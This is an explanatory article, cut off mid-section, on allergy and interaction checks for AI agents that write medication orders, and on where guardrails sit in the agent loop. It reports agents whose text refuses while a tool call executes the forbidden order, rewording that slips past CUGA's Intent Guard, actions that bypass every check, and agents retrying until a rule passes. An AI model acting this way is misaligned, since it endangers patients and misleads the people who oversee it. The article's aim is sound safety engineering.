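# Allergy and medication checks that run before an AI agent plans, and the hazards they miss

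## Drug allergies, interactions and the AI agents that handle medicines

A medication check compares a medicine with a patient's record and raises a warning or stops the order if the two conflict. Pharmacies and hospitals have long used software for this. AI agents are newer. An AI agent is a language model that plans steps and carries them out by calling software tools, such as one that writes medication orders. Such agents are already in use. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* describes a pilot in which one processes prescription renewals. One way to keep an agent from ordering something dangerous is a pre-planning check, which runs on the user's request and the patient's record before the agent plans anything.

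### Allergy, intolerance, interaction, contraindication

An adverse drug reaction is any harmful, unintended response to a medicine at a normal dose. A drug allergy is an adverse drug reaction caused by the immune system. *Quality of Drug Allergy Documentation in a Resource-Limited Paper-Based Hospital in Pakistan* makes this distinction. Hives after a dose of penicillin are a typical allergic reaction. An allergy to one drug can also cause a reaction to a chemically similar one, which clinicians call cross-reactivity. For example, some people with a penicillin allergy also react to cephalosporins, a related group of antibiotics.

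An intolerance is a bad reaction that does not involve the immune system, such as nausea after an antibiotic. Patients and clinicians often label these reactions as allergies. According to *Strategies for Clarifying Penicillin Allergies When Skin Testing Is Not an Option*, more than half of "allergies" are not immune reactions.

A drug-drug interaction is a harmful effect of taking two or more medicines together. *MedGuardBench* (2026), a set of test cases for AI medication checks, gives the example of 400 mg of ibuprofen, which is fine for a healthy adult but dangerous for someone who takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting.

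A contraindication is a situation in which a patient should not take a drug because the risk clearly outweighs any possible benefit. This definition comes from *Specific requirements on content and format of labeling*, a section on drug labels in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. For example, pregnancy is a contraindication for the acne medicine isotretinoin, which causes severe birth defects. A known allergy to a drug is also a contraindication for that drug, so the categories overlap. Here, "hazard" covers all of these categories and means any conflict between a medicine and a patient that could cause harm.

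### How software came to check orders

In the United States, the legal duty to screen prescriptions predates most screening software. A 1990 federal law required pharmacists, from January 1993, to review each Medicaid patient's medicines before dispensing, according to *obra 1990*, a page from Hawaii's Medicaid programme, Med-QUEST. Before the requirement took effect, the trade newsletter Pink Sheet reported that an Oregon official expected pharmacists in most states to begin by doing these reviews by hand.

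The regulation that followed, the eCFR's *Prospective drug review*, is still in force. It lists seven kinds of problem to look for before a pharmacy fills a prescription:

- two drugs from the same class that duplicate each other
- a conflict between the drug and a disease the patient has
- a drug-drug interaction
- a wrong dose
- a wrong length of treatment
- a drug-allergy interaction
- abuse or misuse

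The regulation requires pharmacists to make "a reasonable effort" to keep a profile for each patient, including known allergies, past drug reactions and a comprehensive list of medicines. It does not guarantee that the list is complete.

Hospitals and clinics run a similar comparison when a doctor types an order. In the US, the relevant standard is *§170.315(a)(4) Drug-drug, drug-allergy interaction checks for CPOE*, from ONC, the federal office that certifies health-record software. It requires certified order-entry software to warn the user of conflicts with the patient's medication list and allergy list before the order is complete. Authorised staff can adjust how severe an interaction must be before a warning appears. Vaidya (2026), in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*, reported that ONC cut 14 of the 60 criteria in its certification programme in October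 2026. ONC's earlier *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart* did not include the interaction and allergy check among the proposed cuts.

Such a program mostly does lookups. It finds the product's active ingredients and the drug class of each one. It searches the allergy list for each ingredient, its class, and any class with known cross-reactivity. Then it checks a table for interactions between the new drug and each medicine on the current list. The table can be large. The primary care practices of two Boston teaching hospitals used about 5,000 active interaction rules, according to *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, a study of how their prescribers responded to the warnings.

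*Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* (Légat, Van Laere and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 69 articles and found two designs. Basic systems warn when the patient's allergy list includes the prescribed drug or one that cross-reacts with it. More complex systems also consider context from the patient's record, such as allergy test results or whether the patient has since taken the drug without trouble.

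Both designs need a coded record, in which a clinician has picked each allergy and each medicine from a standard vocabulary. ONC expects certified software to check only this structured data, not scanned letters. A family doctor interviewed for *Approaches to Recording Drug Allergies in Electronic Health Records* called coded entry the main issue because it makes the warning appear the next time someone prescribes the drug. An empty allergy list is also ambiguous, since it may mean that the patient has no allergies or that nobody asked. Légat and colleagues cite a comparison in which only one of five coding systems could record that the answer is unknown.

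In all these systems the software warns and a person decides. With an agent, the next reader of the warning may be another program.

### The agent's loop and where a guardrail can stand

An agent works in a loop. When a user makes a request, the model drafts a plan, which might be to look up the record, choose a dose and write the order. It then makes a tool call, a structured instruction to another program that specifies the action and details such as the drug, the dose and the number of days. The program returns a result, such as the patient's medication list or a confirmation from the pharmacy. The model reads the result and either plans another step or answers the user. A simple renewal might take three or four turns of the loop.

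A guardrail is software outside the agent's reasoning that can stop, change or redirect what the agent does. *guardscope* (2026), a study of which agent actions guardrails inspect, describes toolkits that screen the model's inputs, its outputs and the actions it is about to execute.

A guardrail that runs before the agent plans has access to the request and any record the developer connects to it. It can also direct how the agent carries out the request. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes an agent system called CUGA, in which the request "find primary care doctors near me" triggers a prepared playbook that specifies which tools the agent must use and in what order.

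Later in the process, a tool-call check inspects one specific action just before it happens. CUGA can pause there until a human confirms. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a stricter version in which the model only proposes an action and a separate program decides whether to allow it. The reasoning behind that split applies well to medicines. A tool call can be well-formed but still wrong to make, depending on things outside the call: the current state of the records, earlier actions, or whether somebody gave authorisation. For example, an order for 500 mg of amoxicillin is well-formed even if the patient is allergic to penicillin.

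An output guardrail checks the agent's reply at the end of the loop, before the user sees it. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) treats this as the final enforcement point, which can block a bad answer even after an attack has influenced the agent. But the check runs too late to stop an order that a tool has already sent.

### One patient, three requests

The running example is Joan, a fictional patient in her sixties. Her allergy list has one entry, "PCN: hives, age 6" (PCN is short for penicillin). Her medication list shows warfarin, but nobody has recorded the aspirin she buys at the supermarket. Taking aspirin with warfarin raises the risk of serious bleeding, so Joan is already at risk before she asks for anything.

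Her allergy entry is better than many because it includes the reaction. Most record systems make that field optional, and *Using the Electronic Health Record to Facilitate Drug Allergy Delabeling* reports that 30 to 50% of allergy entries lack the information a clinician needs to judge the risk. But the entry is more than fifty years old, and up to 80% of people with a true penicillin allergy lose it within ten years, according to *Strategies for Clarifying Penicillin Allergies*. A clinician can't tell from the record whether Joan is still allergic.

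She makes three requests to an agent that can write medication orders.

Amoxicillin is a penicillin, but the request "Order amoxicillin" doesn't contain the word "penicillin", and the record has only its abbreviation.

Augmentin, in Joan's phrase "my usual Augmentin", is a brand name for a drug that contains amoxicillin and clavulanate. She may call it "usual" because she has taken it for years without a rash, or because she has mixed up two boxes in her cupboard.

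When a patient asks for "something for my chest infection" without naming a drug, the agent has to choose one. Besides the risk of a penicillin allergy, several common antibiotics strengthen the effect of warfarin.

### Four outcomes and three rates

A check gives a verdict on each request, and the request is either hazardous for this patient or safe. That makes four possible outcomes.

| | The check blocks | The check lets it through |
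|---|---|---|
| **Hazardous for this patient** | Correct block | Missed hazard (false negative) |
| **Safe for this patient** | Over-blocking (false positive) | Correct pass |

Suppose the check blocks Joan's amoxicillin. The block is correct if she is still allergic, but it is over-blocking if her allergy faded decades ago and nothing else makes the drug unsafe for her. Her record is the same in both cases, so counting these outcomes requires a way to establish the truth of each case without relying on the check. *MedGuardBench*, for example, builds its cases on published drug references and has medical annotators validate them.

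Three rates summarise the counts:

- Sensitivity = correct blocks ÷ (correct blocks + missed hazards)
- False-positive rate = over-blocks ÷ (over-blocks + correct passes)
- Share of blocks that are right = correct blocks ÷ (correct blocks + over-blocks)

Papers on language models usually call sensitivity "recall" and the share of blocks that are correct "precision". Sensitivity means little without the false-positive rate, because a check that refuses every request has a sensitivity of 100%.

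The share of right blocks behaves differently from the other two, because it also depends on how common hazards are. Write *s* for sensitivity, *f* for the false-positive rate and *p* for the proportion of requests that are hazardous. Then:

Share of blocks that are right = *s* × *p* ÷ (*s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*))

A test set in which half the cases are dangerous makes a check's blocks look far more trustworthy than they would be in a clinic where few are. Suppose a hypothetical check with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 10% screens 1,000 requests, of which 50 are hazardous. It blocks 45 of the hazardous requests and misses 5, but it also blocks 95 of the 950 safe ones, so about one in three of its 140 blocks is correct. If only 10 of the 1,000 requests are hazardous, the same check makes 9 correct blocks and 99 wrong ones, so about one block in twelve is correct.

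Some checks have a third verdict, the handoff, which refers a case to a clinician when the check cannot clear it. Researchers have to decide whether a handoff counts as a block. Joan might have to wait an hour or a whole weekend for the clinician's decision.

### The argument for checking first

Checking before the agent plans has three advantages. A hard rule, meaning a condition that ordinary program code tests, gives the same result for the same input every time. The agent cannot use a plausible plan to get around the rule, because it has not made a plan yet. And a block at this stage comes before the agent has sent anything to a pharmacy.

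Spelled out, the case has four premises:

1. Every route to an action passes the check.
2. A programmer can write the hazard as a rule.
3. The rule receives true and complete facts.
4. What follows a block or a pass is safe.

The conclusion is that the agent will not harm a patient through the hazard that the rule describes.

Joan's first request illustrates the four premises. Her amoxicillin order has to go through the check, because every route does. The check contains a rule that captures the hazard, such as "no penicillins for a patient with a penicillin allergy". The rule uses correct facts about amoxicillin and Joan, so its verdict is correct. If the check blocks the order, Joan gets a suitable alternative or a clinician's attention, and does not go untreated or take medicine from an old packet in the cupboard. If the order passes, the agent orders the drug that the check cleared, at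 a sensible dose. The conclusion follows only if all four premises hold, and the later sections test them against the evidence.

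## What a check can see before the agent plans, and what it cannot

The argument for checking first assumes that every route to an action goes through the check. Every run starts with a request, and a pre-planning check screens every request, so in one sense it meets this assumption. But the harm to a patient comes from the order, and an agent can write an order that differs from the request the check cleared.

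A check also misses any action that doesn't pass through it. *guardscope* lists 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect, including direct network connections and background processes that keep running after the tool call that started them ends. In one set of test runs, the researchers put a gateway in front of the tools and switched on the agent software's own permission checks. These controls covered all seven tool calls, but eight other actions, such as writing files and opening connections directly, took effect without any check. The runs replayed a fixed list of actions, so they don't show how often a real agent would take those routes.

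A hospital can close most of an agent's routes into the pharmacy's systems by giving it one ordering tool and no other access. The hospital still has to decide where along the remaining route to run the check.

### Three places to check an order

| Position | Information available | Information missing | What a block prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before planning | The request, the patient's record, the organisation's policy | The drug and dose, unless the request names them | The whole run |
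| At the tool call | The exact drug, dose and duration, plus the record if the developer connects it | Orders the agent has not yet proposed | That order |
| On the final answer | The finished text and, in some designs, a log of the tool calls | Nothing about the order, if the log is complete | The message, but not an order already sent |

Wolters Kluwer's *Trusted medication intelligence to support high-stakes clinical decisions* (2026) argues that allergy, interaction and dosing checkers should "precede any LLM interaction" because fixed rules are consistent. The company sells drug data and could profit from this recommendation, but the consistency is a real advantage. The article also calls for strong governance at the final stage of the workflow, so it supports a later check as well as an early one.

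*GuardianAgentBench* (2026), a set of tests that sorts agents' failures by type, puts its guardrails at the tool call. Each guardrail receives the agent's current plan, the proposed call and the details the agent would send. It then passes the call, blocks it or returns feedback, such as a note that the user's ID is missing. The agent can revise and retry up to a set limit, after which the guardrail blocks the call permanently and alerts a human. Retrying suits a missing ID better than a drug allergy, because an agent that keeps proposing antibiotics until one passes is in effect searching for a gap in the rules.

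Google Cloud sells a check that runs at the same point. Its *Semantic governance overview* describes a service that tests each proposed tool call against policies the customer writes in ordinary language, and denies calls that violate those policies or depart from what the user wanted.

*AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) favours checking just before the reply, because checking every tool call would add a noticeable delay. Its guardrail evaluates the reply together with the tool calls and results that produced it, which provide far more context than the request alone. This timing is reasonable for an agent that only answers questions, but it is too late for one that writes orders, because the orders may already have been placed.

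*The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) gives some idea of how much less a late check helps. In one experiment, language-model agents worked in a chain, each passing its work to the next. A check on figures at the end of the chain cut the rate of false content by 2.3 percentage points, while the same check after every agent cut it by 44.5. Part of that gap comes from the design, since no agent remained to correct errors flagged at the end. Similarly, if a medication agent has already sent its order, a check may flag an error too late for the agent to correct it.

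### When the text refuses and the tool call goes ahead

A guardrail that reads only the final message can also miss a harmful tool call. Joan could read "I can't order amoxicillin because of your penicillin allergy" while the amoxicillin order sits in the pharmacy's queue. *Mind the GAP* (2026) found runs, in every model it tested, in which the text refused a harmful request while a tool call carried it out. When the instructions encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 attempted a forbidden call in 211 (79%) of the 266 runs in which its text refused. When the instructions stressed safety, the rate for Claude was 1%, so the problem depends heavily on the model and its instructions.

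Testing an agent in chat isn't enough either, because a model that refuses a harmful request there may still act on it when it has tools. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, gave five open models matched versions of the same requests, once as plain chat and once with tools available. Healthcare was one of four fields, with tools for retrieving a patient's record and drafting a medication plan. Of the harmful requests that a model refused in chat, between 10% and 52% led to an unsafe tool call in the matched run, depending on the model. The versions with tools also mentioned those tools by name, so some of the difference may come from the wording. Compared with neutral instructions, instructions with safety reminders lowered the rate in all five models, from 25% to 3% in Gemma 3 27B but only from 63% to 39% in Qwen3-14B.

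### How CUGA's Intent Guard decides

IBM's CUGA, the agent system whose playbooks appeared in the previous section, applies policies at five points in a run. The policy that runs before planning is the Intent Guard. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* describes how it works, and *Introducing CUGA Policies*, a post by CUGA's developers Marreed, Adi and colleagues, gives its settings.

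1. The software searches the request for the policy's keywords. It ignores capital letters and accepts a match anywhere in the text, even inside a longer word.
2. Some policies describe an intent in a sentence instead. For these, the software converts the request and the description into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that lie close together when two texts have similar meanings. The policy matches if the similarity exceeds a threshold, 0.7 by default.
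3. If several policies match, a language model chooses one and gives a confidence score and a justification. The software drops the match if the confidence is below the threshold.
4. If the chosen policy is an Intent Guard, the run ends. The user receives a prepared response, and the agent never processes the request.

Only the keyword stage is fully a hard rule, and it works poorly for medicines. A guard with the keyword "penicillin" does not fire on "Order amoxicillin", while one with the keyword "ASA", a common abbreviation for aspirin, fires on "nasal spray" because "nasal" contains those letters. A developer could list every penicillin, brand name and misspelling, but looking up the drug in a proper database would then be simpler.

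The developers suggest combining a keyword with a described intent, to cover both exact phrases and paraphrases. But they also say that every trigger in a policy's list must match before the policy activates. A paraphrase that avoids the keyword is therefore never compared with the described intent, and the combined guard catches less than either trigger would alone. Two separate guards, one for each trigger, would avoid this.

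CUGA can also test stored facts about the session, so a developer who loads Joan's allergy list there could write a guard that applies only to her. But the developers' post describes no drug lookup. It also describes a master switch that silently skips every policy when it is off. A medication service would instead need to stop orders when the check stops running.

In the paper's demonstration, a user asks CUGA to "delete every contact in CRM", meaning the customer database, and the Intent Guard ends the run. When an attacker rewords the request, the guard does not fire, and the agent writes code to delete a database. A different policy, Tool Approval, searches that code for sensitive tools and pauses until a human confirms. It works because it inspects what the agent is about to do, however the request was worded. But it can also be set to approve actions automatically. In one of the developers'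 examples, a bulk email goes out if nobody responds within 300 seconds. With the same setting, a medication order would go through if a busy clinician did not respond in time.

### What CUGA's benchmarks measured

The IBM team tested the policy system on two sets of office tasks with three language models. On 27 health-insurance tasks, the agent completed 70% to 81% correctly without policies and 96% to 100% with them. On 26 business-process tasks, it completed 28.5% to 50% correctly without policies and 66.2% to 82.3% with them. The policies also made the agent process roughly one and a half to three times as much text.

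These are large gains in task success, but the paper doesn't report what share of forbidden requests the Intent Guard let through or what share of legitimate ones it stopped. If none of the 27 insurance tasks was hazardous, an agent could complete them all and still let every hazardous request through.

A further test, on the business tasks alone, added policies in stages. The paper credits part of the improvement to an "Intent Guard" that taught the agent to decline questions it had no means of answering. But the appendix lists that policy as a playbook, which means instructions inserted into the model's prompt. It lists the other four policies as three playbooks and a tool guide, a note added to a tool's description. So this test seems to contain no Intent Guard. In one task, the request did not match the policy's triggers, and the agent called an unreliable tool when it should have declined.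 With all five policies active, it failed that task in all three runs.

### A request that names no drug

When Joan asks for "something for my chest infection", a pre-planning check can find that she is allergic to penicillin and takes warfarin, but it has no drug to check against either fact. Blocking the request for that reason would mean refusing every patient who describes a symptom without naming a drug, but if the check passes the request, the antibiotic that the agent then chooses will not have been checked.

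A check is more useful if it passes the request with restrictions attached, such as "no penicillins, and nothing that strengthens warfarin unless a clinician agrees". In CUGA, a playbook could add these restrictions, but the model would still have to follow them. The CUGA paper criticises other systems for relying on the model to follow instructions, which it calls "inherently probabilistic", and the same objection applies to a playbook.

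*From Guardrails to Compilers*, a paper by Zheng, Chua and colleagues for a 2026 workshop at the database conference VLDB, describes a similar case from cancer care. A doctor asks an agent what drug treatments a patient with advanced bowel cancer could have. The question names no drug. The patient's tumour has a mutation in the KRAS gene, which rules out the drug cetuximab, but a language model might propose it anyway. The paper proposes turning the request into an explicit plan of steps, with checks before, during and after them. Once the model has drafted its candidate treatments, a rule compares each one with the mutation and replaces any recommendation of cetuximab with a warning.

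The plan's scheduler may reorder or skip minor checks to save time, but not contraindication checks. The paper separates these hard limits from softer guidelines, which a clinician may override with a signature and a recorded reason. It is a proposal without a working system, so it has no error rates. Its example still shows that the rule can't run until the model has named a drug.

### A substitution after the check

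Suppose Joan has a urinary infection and asks for the antibiotic nitrofurantoin. The pre-planning check passes it because it is not a penicillin and has no major interaction with warfarin. The agent sends the order, but the pharmacy's system reports that the drug is out of stock. The agent then plans another step and orders co-trimoxazole, which also treats urinary infections. Co-trimoxazole slows the breakdown of warfarin, and the combination can cause serious bleeding. The check correctly passed nitrofurantoin, but it missed this danger because it ran before the agent chose co-trimoxazole.

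HL7, which writes the main standards for exchanging health data, defines two moments when hospital ordering software can call an outside checking service. The first, *order-select*, occurs when a clinician picks a drug, when the dose and other details may still be missing. The second, *order-sign*, occurs just before the clinician signs, when the order has its dose, quantity and route. The signing check can run again if someone revises the order.

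Both standards were written for a clinician at a screen. A developer can apply the same idea to an agent by treating the tool call that sends the order as the clinician's signature. Co-trimoxazole would then need its own check, however the agent chose it. Passing an early check should count only for the drug checked.

### Two orders that are unsafe together

A check at the tool call can still miss a hazard if it compares each order only with the record. Dan, another fictional patient, has no allergies and takes no medicines. He asks the agent to treat his chest infection and high cholesterol, and it plans to order clarithromycin for the infection and simvastatin for the cholesterol. Clarithromycin blocks the enzyme that clears simvastatin from the body, and the build-up can destroy muscle tissue and damage the kidneys. Neither drug conflicts with Dan's empty medication list, so both orders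 can pass if the agent sends them seconds apart, before the clarithromycin is added to the list.

Under HL7's standards, the checking service receives all the unsigned orders from the session at both moments. HL7 explains that pending orders may not be in the record yet. An agent's tool-call check needs the same list, plus any orders the agent has already sent.

Zheng, Chua and colleagues describe the equivalent problem in data security, where an agent makes several permitted queries that together combine data in a way the rules forbid. They would reject such a plan before its first step. Checking the whole plan also helps decide which drug to hold back. In Dan's case, a check that works order by order stops whichever drug comes second, which might be the antibiotic. The usual clinical solution is to hold back the simvastatin until the patient finishes the clarithromycin, and a check can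 suggest that only if it sees both orders.

### A record that changes after the check

Joan's nitrofurantoin order might wait three hours for a clinician to confirm it. The order's earlier pass on the allergy check becomes wrong if a nurse adds a past reaction to nitrofurantoin to Joan's record during that time, but not if the nurse only corrects Joan's phone number.

Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, tested this kind of gap on sixteen computer-administration tasks, such as deleting files and granting access. They scripted database changes to occur between the check and the action. Some changes made the action unsafe and others were harmless. When the software checked first and wrote in a separate step, 45.5% of trials ended in an unsafe write, the same rate as with no check. Because the changes were scripted, this figure does not estimate how often records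 change in practice, but it does mean that a check gives no protection against a change that comes after it.

One remedy is to give each record a version number that rises with every edit, and to refuse the action if the number has changed since the agent read the record. This prevented every unsafe write in the main test, but it also stopped the action after 80% of the harmless changes. For example, an edit to a phone number would delay Joan's antibiotic. The version number must also come from the software's own log of what the agent read. When the guard used the number that the language model wrote in its proposal, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes.

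The better remedy was to test the safety condition again inside the database operation that makes the change. This test blocked nothing after the harmless changes and stopped every hazard that its conditions covered. It took a median of 0.19 milliseconds, so the delay that *AgentDoG 1.5* warns about is negligible for a rule this simple. However, it missed all five hazards that the researchers placed outside the stated conditions. Medication orders are also harder to check this way because the allergy list and the pharmacy's queue are often in different systems. No single database operation then covers both, so the hospital would have to coordinate them.

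### When the message is the action

Sometimes the final message is what needs checking. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system that interviews patients but must leave any individual diagnosis or treatment advice to a physician. A separate guardrail agent screens each message before the patient receives it and rewrites any that contains such advice, with up to three attempts per turn. The rule forbids giving the patient this advice, so the system can't break it until it sends the message.

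The researchers tested the system in 60 simulated consultations with actors. Physicians who reviewed the transcripts found that 90% contained no individual medical advice. Under the same rule, the figure was 91.7% for nurse practitioners and physician assistants and 71.7% for primary care physicians. The interviewing model also had instructions to avoid advice, so the 90% doesn't measure the guardrail's sensitivity, which is the share of slips it caught. It doesn't measure allergy safety either, because this guardrail doesn't test for allergies.

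### What to check early and what to check again

The premise holds for requests but not for orders, which limits what an early pass can mean, but the early check is still useful. It can stop "Order amoxicillin" before the agent does any work. It can reject requests that no choice of drug would make acceptable, such as a request for a medicine that the service's policy excludes, and it can send Joan to a clinician if she is severely breathless with her chest infection. It can also find missing facts while there is still time to get them. For example, asking Joan which medicines she buys without a prescription might reveal the aspirin that nobody recorded.

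The second check belongs at the tool call that sends the order. It should test the exact drug, dose and duration against a fresh copy of the record and against every other order in the plan. If any of this information is unavailable, the order should wait. An agent that also gives advice needs a check on its messages, because it can tell Joan to take ibuprofen for her back without making a tool call. The next section reports how well rules work at the tool call.

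## Turning a written medication policy into a rule that software can test

The second premise in the argument for checking first is that a programmer can write the hazard as a rule. This is largely true for drug allergies, where the rule takes a few lines and hospital software has long applied versions of it. The tables the rule uses and its handling of missing facts are harder to get right.

### A drug-allergy check in pseudocode

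The check below takes a drug and the patient's allergy list, and returns BLOCK, PASS or UNKNOWN.

```
check(drug, allergy_list):
    ingredients = look_up_ingredients(drug)
    if ingredients not found:                       return UNKNOWN
    if allergy_list is empty:                       return UNKNOWN
    if allergy_list is "no known drug allergies":   return PASS

    unresolved = false
    for each entry in allergy_list:
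        allergen = look_up_allergen(entry)    # an ingredient or a drug class
        if allergen not found:
            unresolved = true
        else:
            for each ingredient in ingredients:
                if ingredient is the allergen
                   or ingredient belongs to the allergen's class
                   or the cross-reactivity table pairs them:
                    return BLOCK

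    if unresolved:   return UNKNOWN
    return PASS
```

The check blocks if any entry on the list matches, even if the software can't resolve another entry. It passes only if the software resolves every entry and none match.

Joan first requests amoxicillin, which has one ingredient. Her allergy entry, "PCN: hives, age 6", resolves to the penicillin class if the database lists PCN as an abbreviation. Amoxicillin belongs to that class, so the check returns BLOCK. Her second request, for "my usual Augmentin", resolves to amoxicillin and clavulanate. Only amoxicillin is a penicillin, but one match is enough for the check to return BLOCK again. A check that compared names without looking up ingredients would pass both requests. If the database doesn't list PCN, both requests return UNKNOWN.

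The cross-reactivity table requires medical judgement. Suppose the agent orders cefazolin for Joan instead. Cefazolin is a cephalosporin, so a table that pairs penicillins with all cephalosporins would block the order. A more detailed table would allow it with the same code, because cefazolin's side chain, the part of the molecule behind most of these cross-reactions, differs from those of the penicillins. A pharmacist or a drug-data company has to decide which pairs go into the table, and a programmer can't work that out from the policy.

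Looking up the allergy entry can also go wrong. FHIR is HL7's format for exchanging health data. In its definition of an allergy entry, as published by the health-record software company Medplum, the entry's code can stand for a substance, a product, an allergic condition or a negative statement such as "No latex allergy". A program that only searched for "latex" would mistake that statement for an allergy. Record systems also differ in how they connect allergy terms to prescribing alerts, according to guidance from GP Connect, a service for sharing family doctors' records in England. The same entry might therefore trigger a block in one system but not in another.

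### "No known allergies" and an empty list

The pseudocode passes a patient whose record contains "no known drug allergies" but returns UNKNOWN for an empty list, in case nobody asked.

A change request to HL7, linked to a 2021 ballot, objected to using one code both for patients without allergies and for patients nobody had asked about allergies, with a separate status field to tell them apart. Software that ignored the status field would treat patients nobody had asked as having no allergies, which the request warned could cause harm. HL7 accepted the change with modifications.

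The meaning of an empty allergy list still depends on the system. Oracle's *AllergyIntolerance REST Endpoints* describes a hospital record system with separate codes for "no known allergies" and "no known medication allergies". An empty response in that system means that nobody asked. The system rejects either code if the patient already has an active allergy, and cancels the code when someone adds an allergy. By contrast, TELUS Health's *DwAllergyIntolerance* (2026) describes a Canadian record system in which a patient with no allergies has no entries.

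If a developer moved the check from Oracle's system to TELUS Health's, it would return UNKNOWN for every patient without allergies. Making an empty allergy list return PASS would fix this, but it would also pass any patient whom nobody had asked about allergies. A safer fix is to store the answer to that question outside the list, with a date.

Soarian Clinicals, another of Oracle's hospital products, does not separate allergies from intolerances, so the check would block an antibiotic that once gave the patient nausea.

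### Failing closed and failing open

When a rule returns UNKNOWN, the system can either fail open and let the order through, or fail closed and hold it until someone supplies the missing fact, often through a handoff to a clinician. The same choice arises when the check itself breaks down, for example because the drug database is offline. CUGA fails open when its master switch is off, because it then skips every policy.

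Failing closed is the better default for an agent that writes medication orders, but it delays some orders. If a clinic has never asked 200 of its 1,000 patients about allergies, failing closed holds the first order for each of those 200, whatever the drug. Asking the patient during the conversation avoids most of that delay and improves the record for the next order.

Developers have to choose between failing open and failing closed for each fact, as well as for the system as a whole. A check may fail closed when its database is offline but still fail open when the allergy list is empty.

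### From 88 requirements to 23 rules

A hospital's policy for an AI agent would cover many hazards besides allergies. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) examined how much of such a policy can be written as code. The study used MedAgentBench, a simulated medical-record system with 300 tasks, such as checking a patient's record or ordering a medicine.

MedAgentBench has no safety policy, so the researchers generated one. GPT-5.2 drafted 50 requirements from a description of the agent and its tools. Another 38 came from an automated hazard analysis, which lists ways the system could cause harm and derives requirements to prevent them. No medical expert took part. The researchers then sorted the requirements by hand.

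| Stage | Requirements left | What dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| Machine draft | 88 | |
| In scope for the agent | 57 | 31 that only gave information, concerned the wider system or were impossible with the available tools |
| Enforceable by code | 34 | 23 that code could not test, such as remaining neutral in tone |
| Implemented | 23 | 10 that needed medical knowledge, and 1 that the benchmark already enforced |

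The researchers found that code could enforce 60% of the in-scope medical requirements, compared with 82% for an airline's customer-service agent and 94% for an in-car voice assistant. Simple tests, such as comparing a user's ID with the name on a booking, were enough for most of the enforceable requirements in all three policies.

The ten that needed medical knowledge, such as which dosage units are appropriate for which drug, matter most for medicines. Code can express such rules, but someone has to supply the facts. Hong and colleagues note that an expert could have listed them, but they didn't have one available. An allergy check has the same problem with cross-reactivity.

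### Why the unsafe-run rate is 0%

The researchers ran the agent with three sets of tools. The first let it compose its own web requests to the record system. The second consisted of eight fixed tools, and the third added the 23 rules to those eight tools. The researchers also wrote 50 tasks in which a simulated user tried to manipulate the agent into breaking one of the rules.

| Tasks | Tools | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
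|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Free-form requests | 39% | 64% |
| Ordinary | Eight fixed tools | 23% | 59% |
| Ordinary | Eight tools with 23 rules | 0% | 67% |
| Hostile | Free-form requests | 78% | not measured |
| Hostile | Eight fixed tools | 62% | not measured |
| Hostile | Eight tools with 23 rules | 0% | not measured |

The guardrail's 0% follows from the definitions. A run counts as unsafe if the agent carries out a call that breaks at least one of the 23 rules, and the guardrail rejects every such call. No run can therefore be unsafe, whichever model drives the agent and whatever the user asks. Hong and colleagues say that they measured violations only in the conditions without the guardrail and gave the guardrail 0% "by construction".

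A language model that judges each call can't offer this guarantee, but the guarantee covers only those 23 rules. A dangerous order that breaks none of them counts as a safe run. An earlier version of the paper, *Symbolic Guardrails for Domain-Specific Agents*, cites prescribing contraindicated drugs as an example of a rare failure with serious consequences. Rules written without medical knowledge are unlikely to catch such a failure.

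The rates without the guardrail are more informative. GPT-5 broke at least one of the 23 rules in 23% of ordinary runs with the fixed tools, even though the agent's instructions contained the full policy in every condition. The true rate may be a little lower, because the researchers also counted a run as unsafe if the agent could not supply a detail that a rule needed. Newer models would probably do better, since replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 in the airline tests cut the unsafe rate from 52% to 20%. But none of these rates is close to zero, which is a good reason to put a requirement in code wherever code can test it.

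The rules did not reduce task success. The rise from 59% to 67% is statistically significant, but the difference between 67% and the 64% with free-form requests is not. Hong and colleagues suggest that a rejected call returns an error message explaining the problem, so the agent can correct the call and try again.

### The Cedar allergy rule

Writing 23 rules by hand takes time, and a hospital's policy may have hundreds. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, had a language model translate the same 88 requirements into Cedar, an open-source language from Amazon Web Services for specifying which actions a user or program may take. All three work at Sondera, which publishes the software that applies the rules to agents.

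The translation goes through three steps:

1. Gemini 3 Pro drafts Cedar rules from the policy, the agent's instructions and the descriptions of its tools.
2. An ordinary program checks the draft for syntax errors, contradictions and rules that have no effect. It sends any errors back to the model, which can retry up to three times.
3. A second language model judges whether the rules match the meaning of the policy.

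Claude Opus 4.7 also copied some constraints from the code of Hong and colleagues' tools to make the comparison fair. Cedar applies the finished rules without a language model, so a user can't change a verdict through persuasion. A security engineer can read every rule in advance.

One policy requirement is that the user must confirm that someone has reviewed the patient's allergies before the agent sends a medication order. The Cedar rule forbids the order unless a stored flag named `user_confirmed_allergy_check` is true. A separate program sets the flag when an earlier message from the user matches a pattern. A comment in the code lists the pattern's words as "allergy", "checked", "reviewed", "verified", "none" and "nkda", which stands for "no known drug allergies".

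Neither the rule nor the flag depends on which drug the agent is ordering or what is on the patient's allergy list. Suppose Joan writes, "Order amoxicillin. I should mention my penicillin allergy." If one word is enough to set the flag, as the comment suggests, the word "allergy" makes it true and the rule allows the order. If she writes only "Order nitrofurantoin", the rule blocks the order, even though that drug is safe with her penicillin allergy.

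The allergy rule rarely blocked an order in the tests. Mondl and colleagues ran their rules on recordings of Hong and colleagues' agents, and the allergy rule fired three times. Another rule, which requires each medication order to include a drug code, fired 63 times. Both rules apply to every medication order, so the allergy rule must have passed at least 60 orders. Mondl and colleagues do not report whether any of the drugs in those orders conflicted with the patient's allergies.

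### Proxy rules

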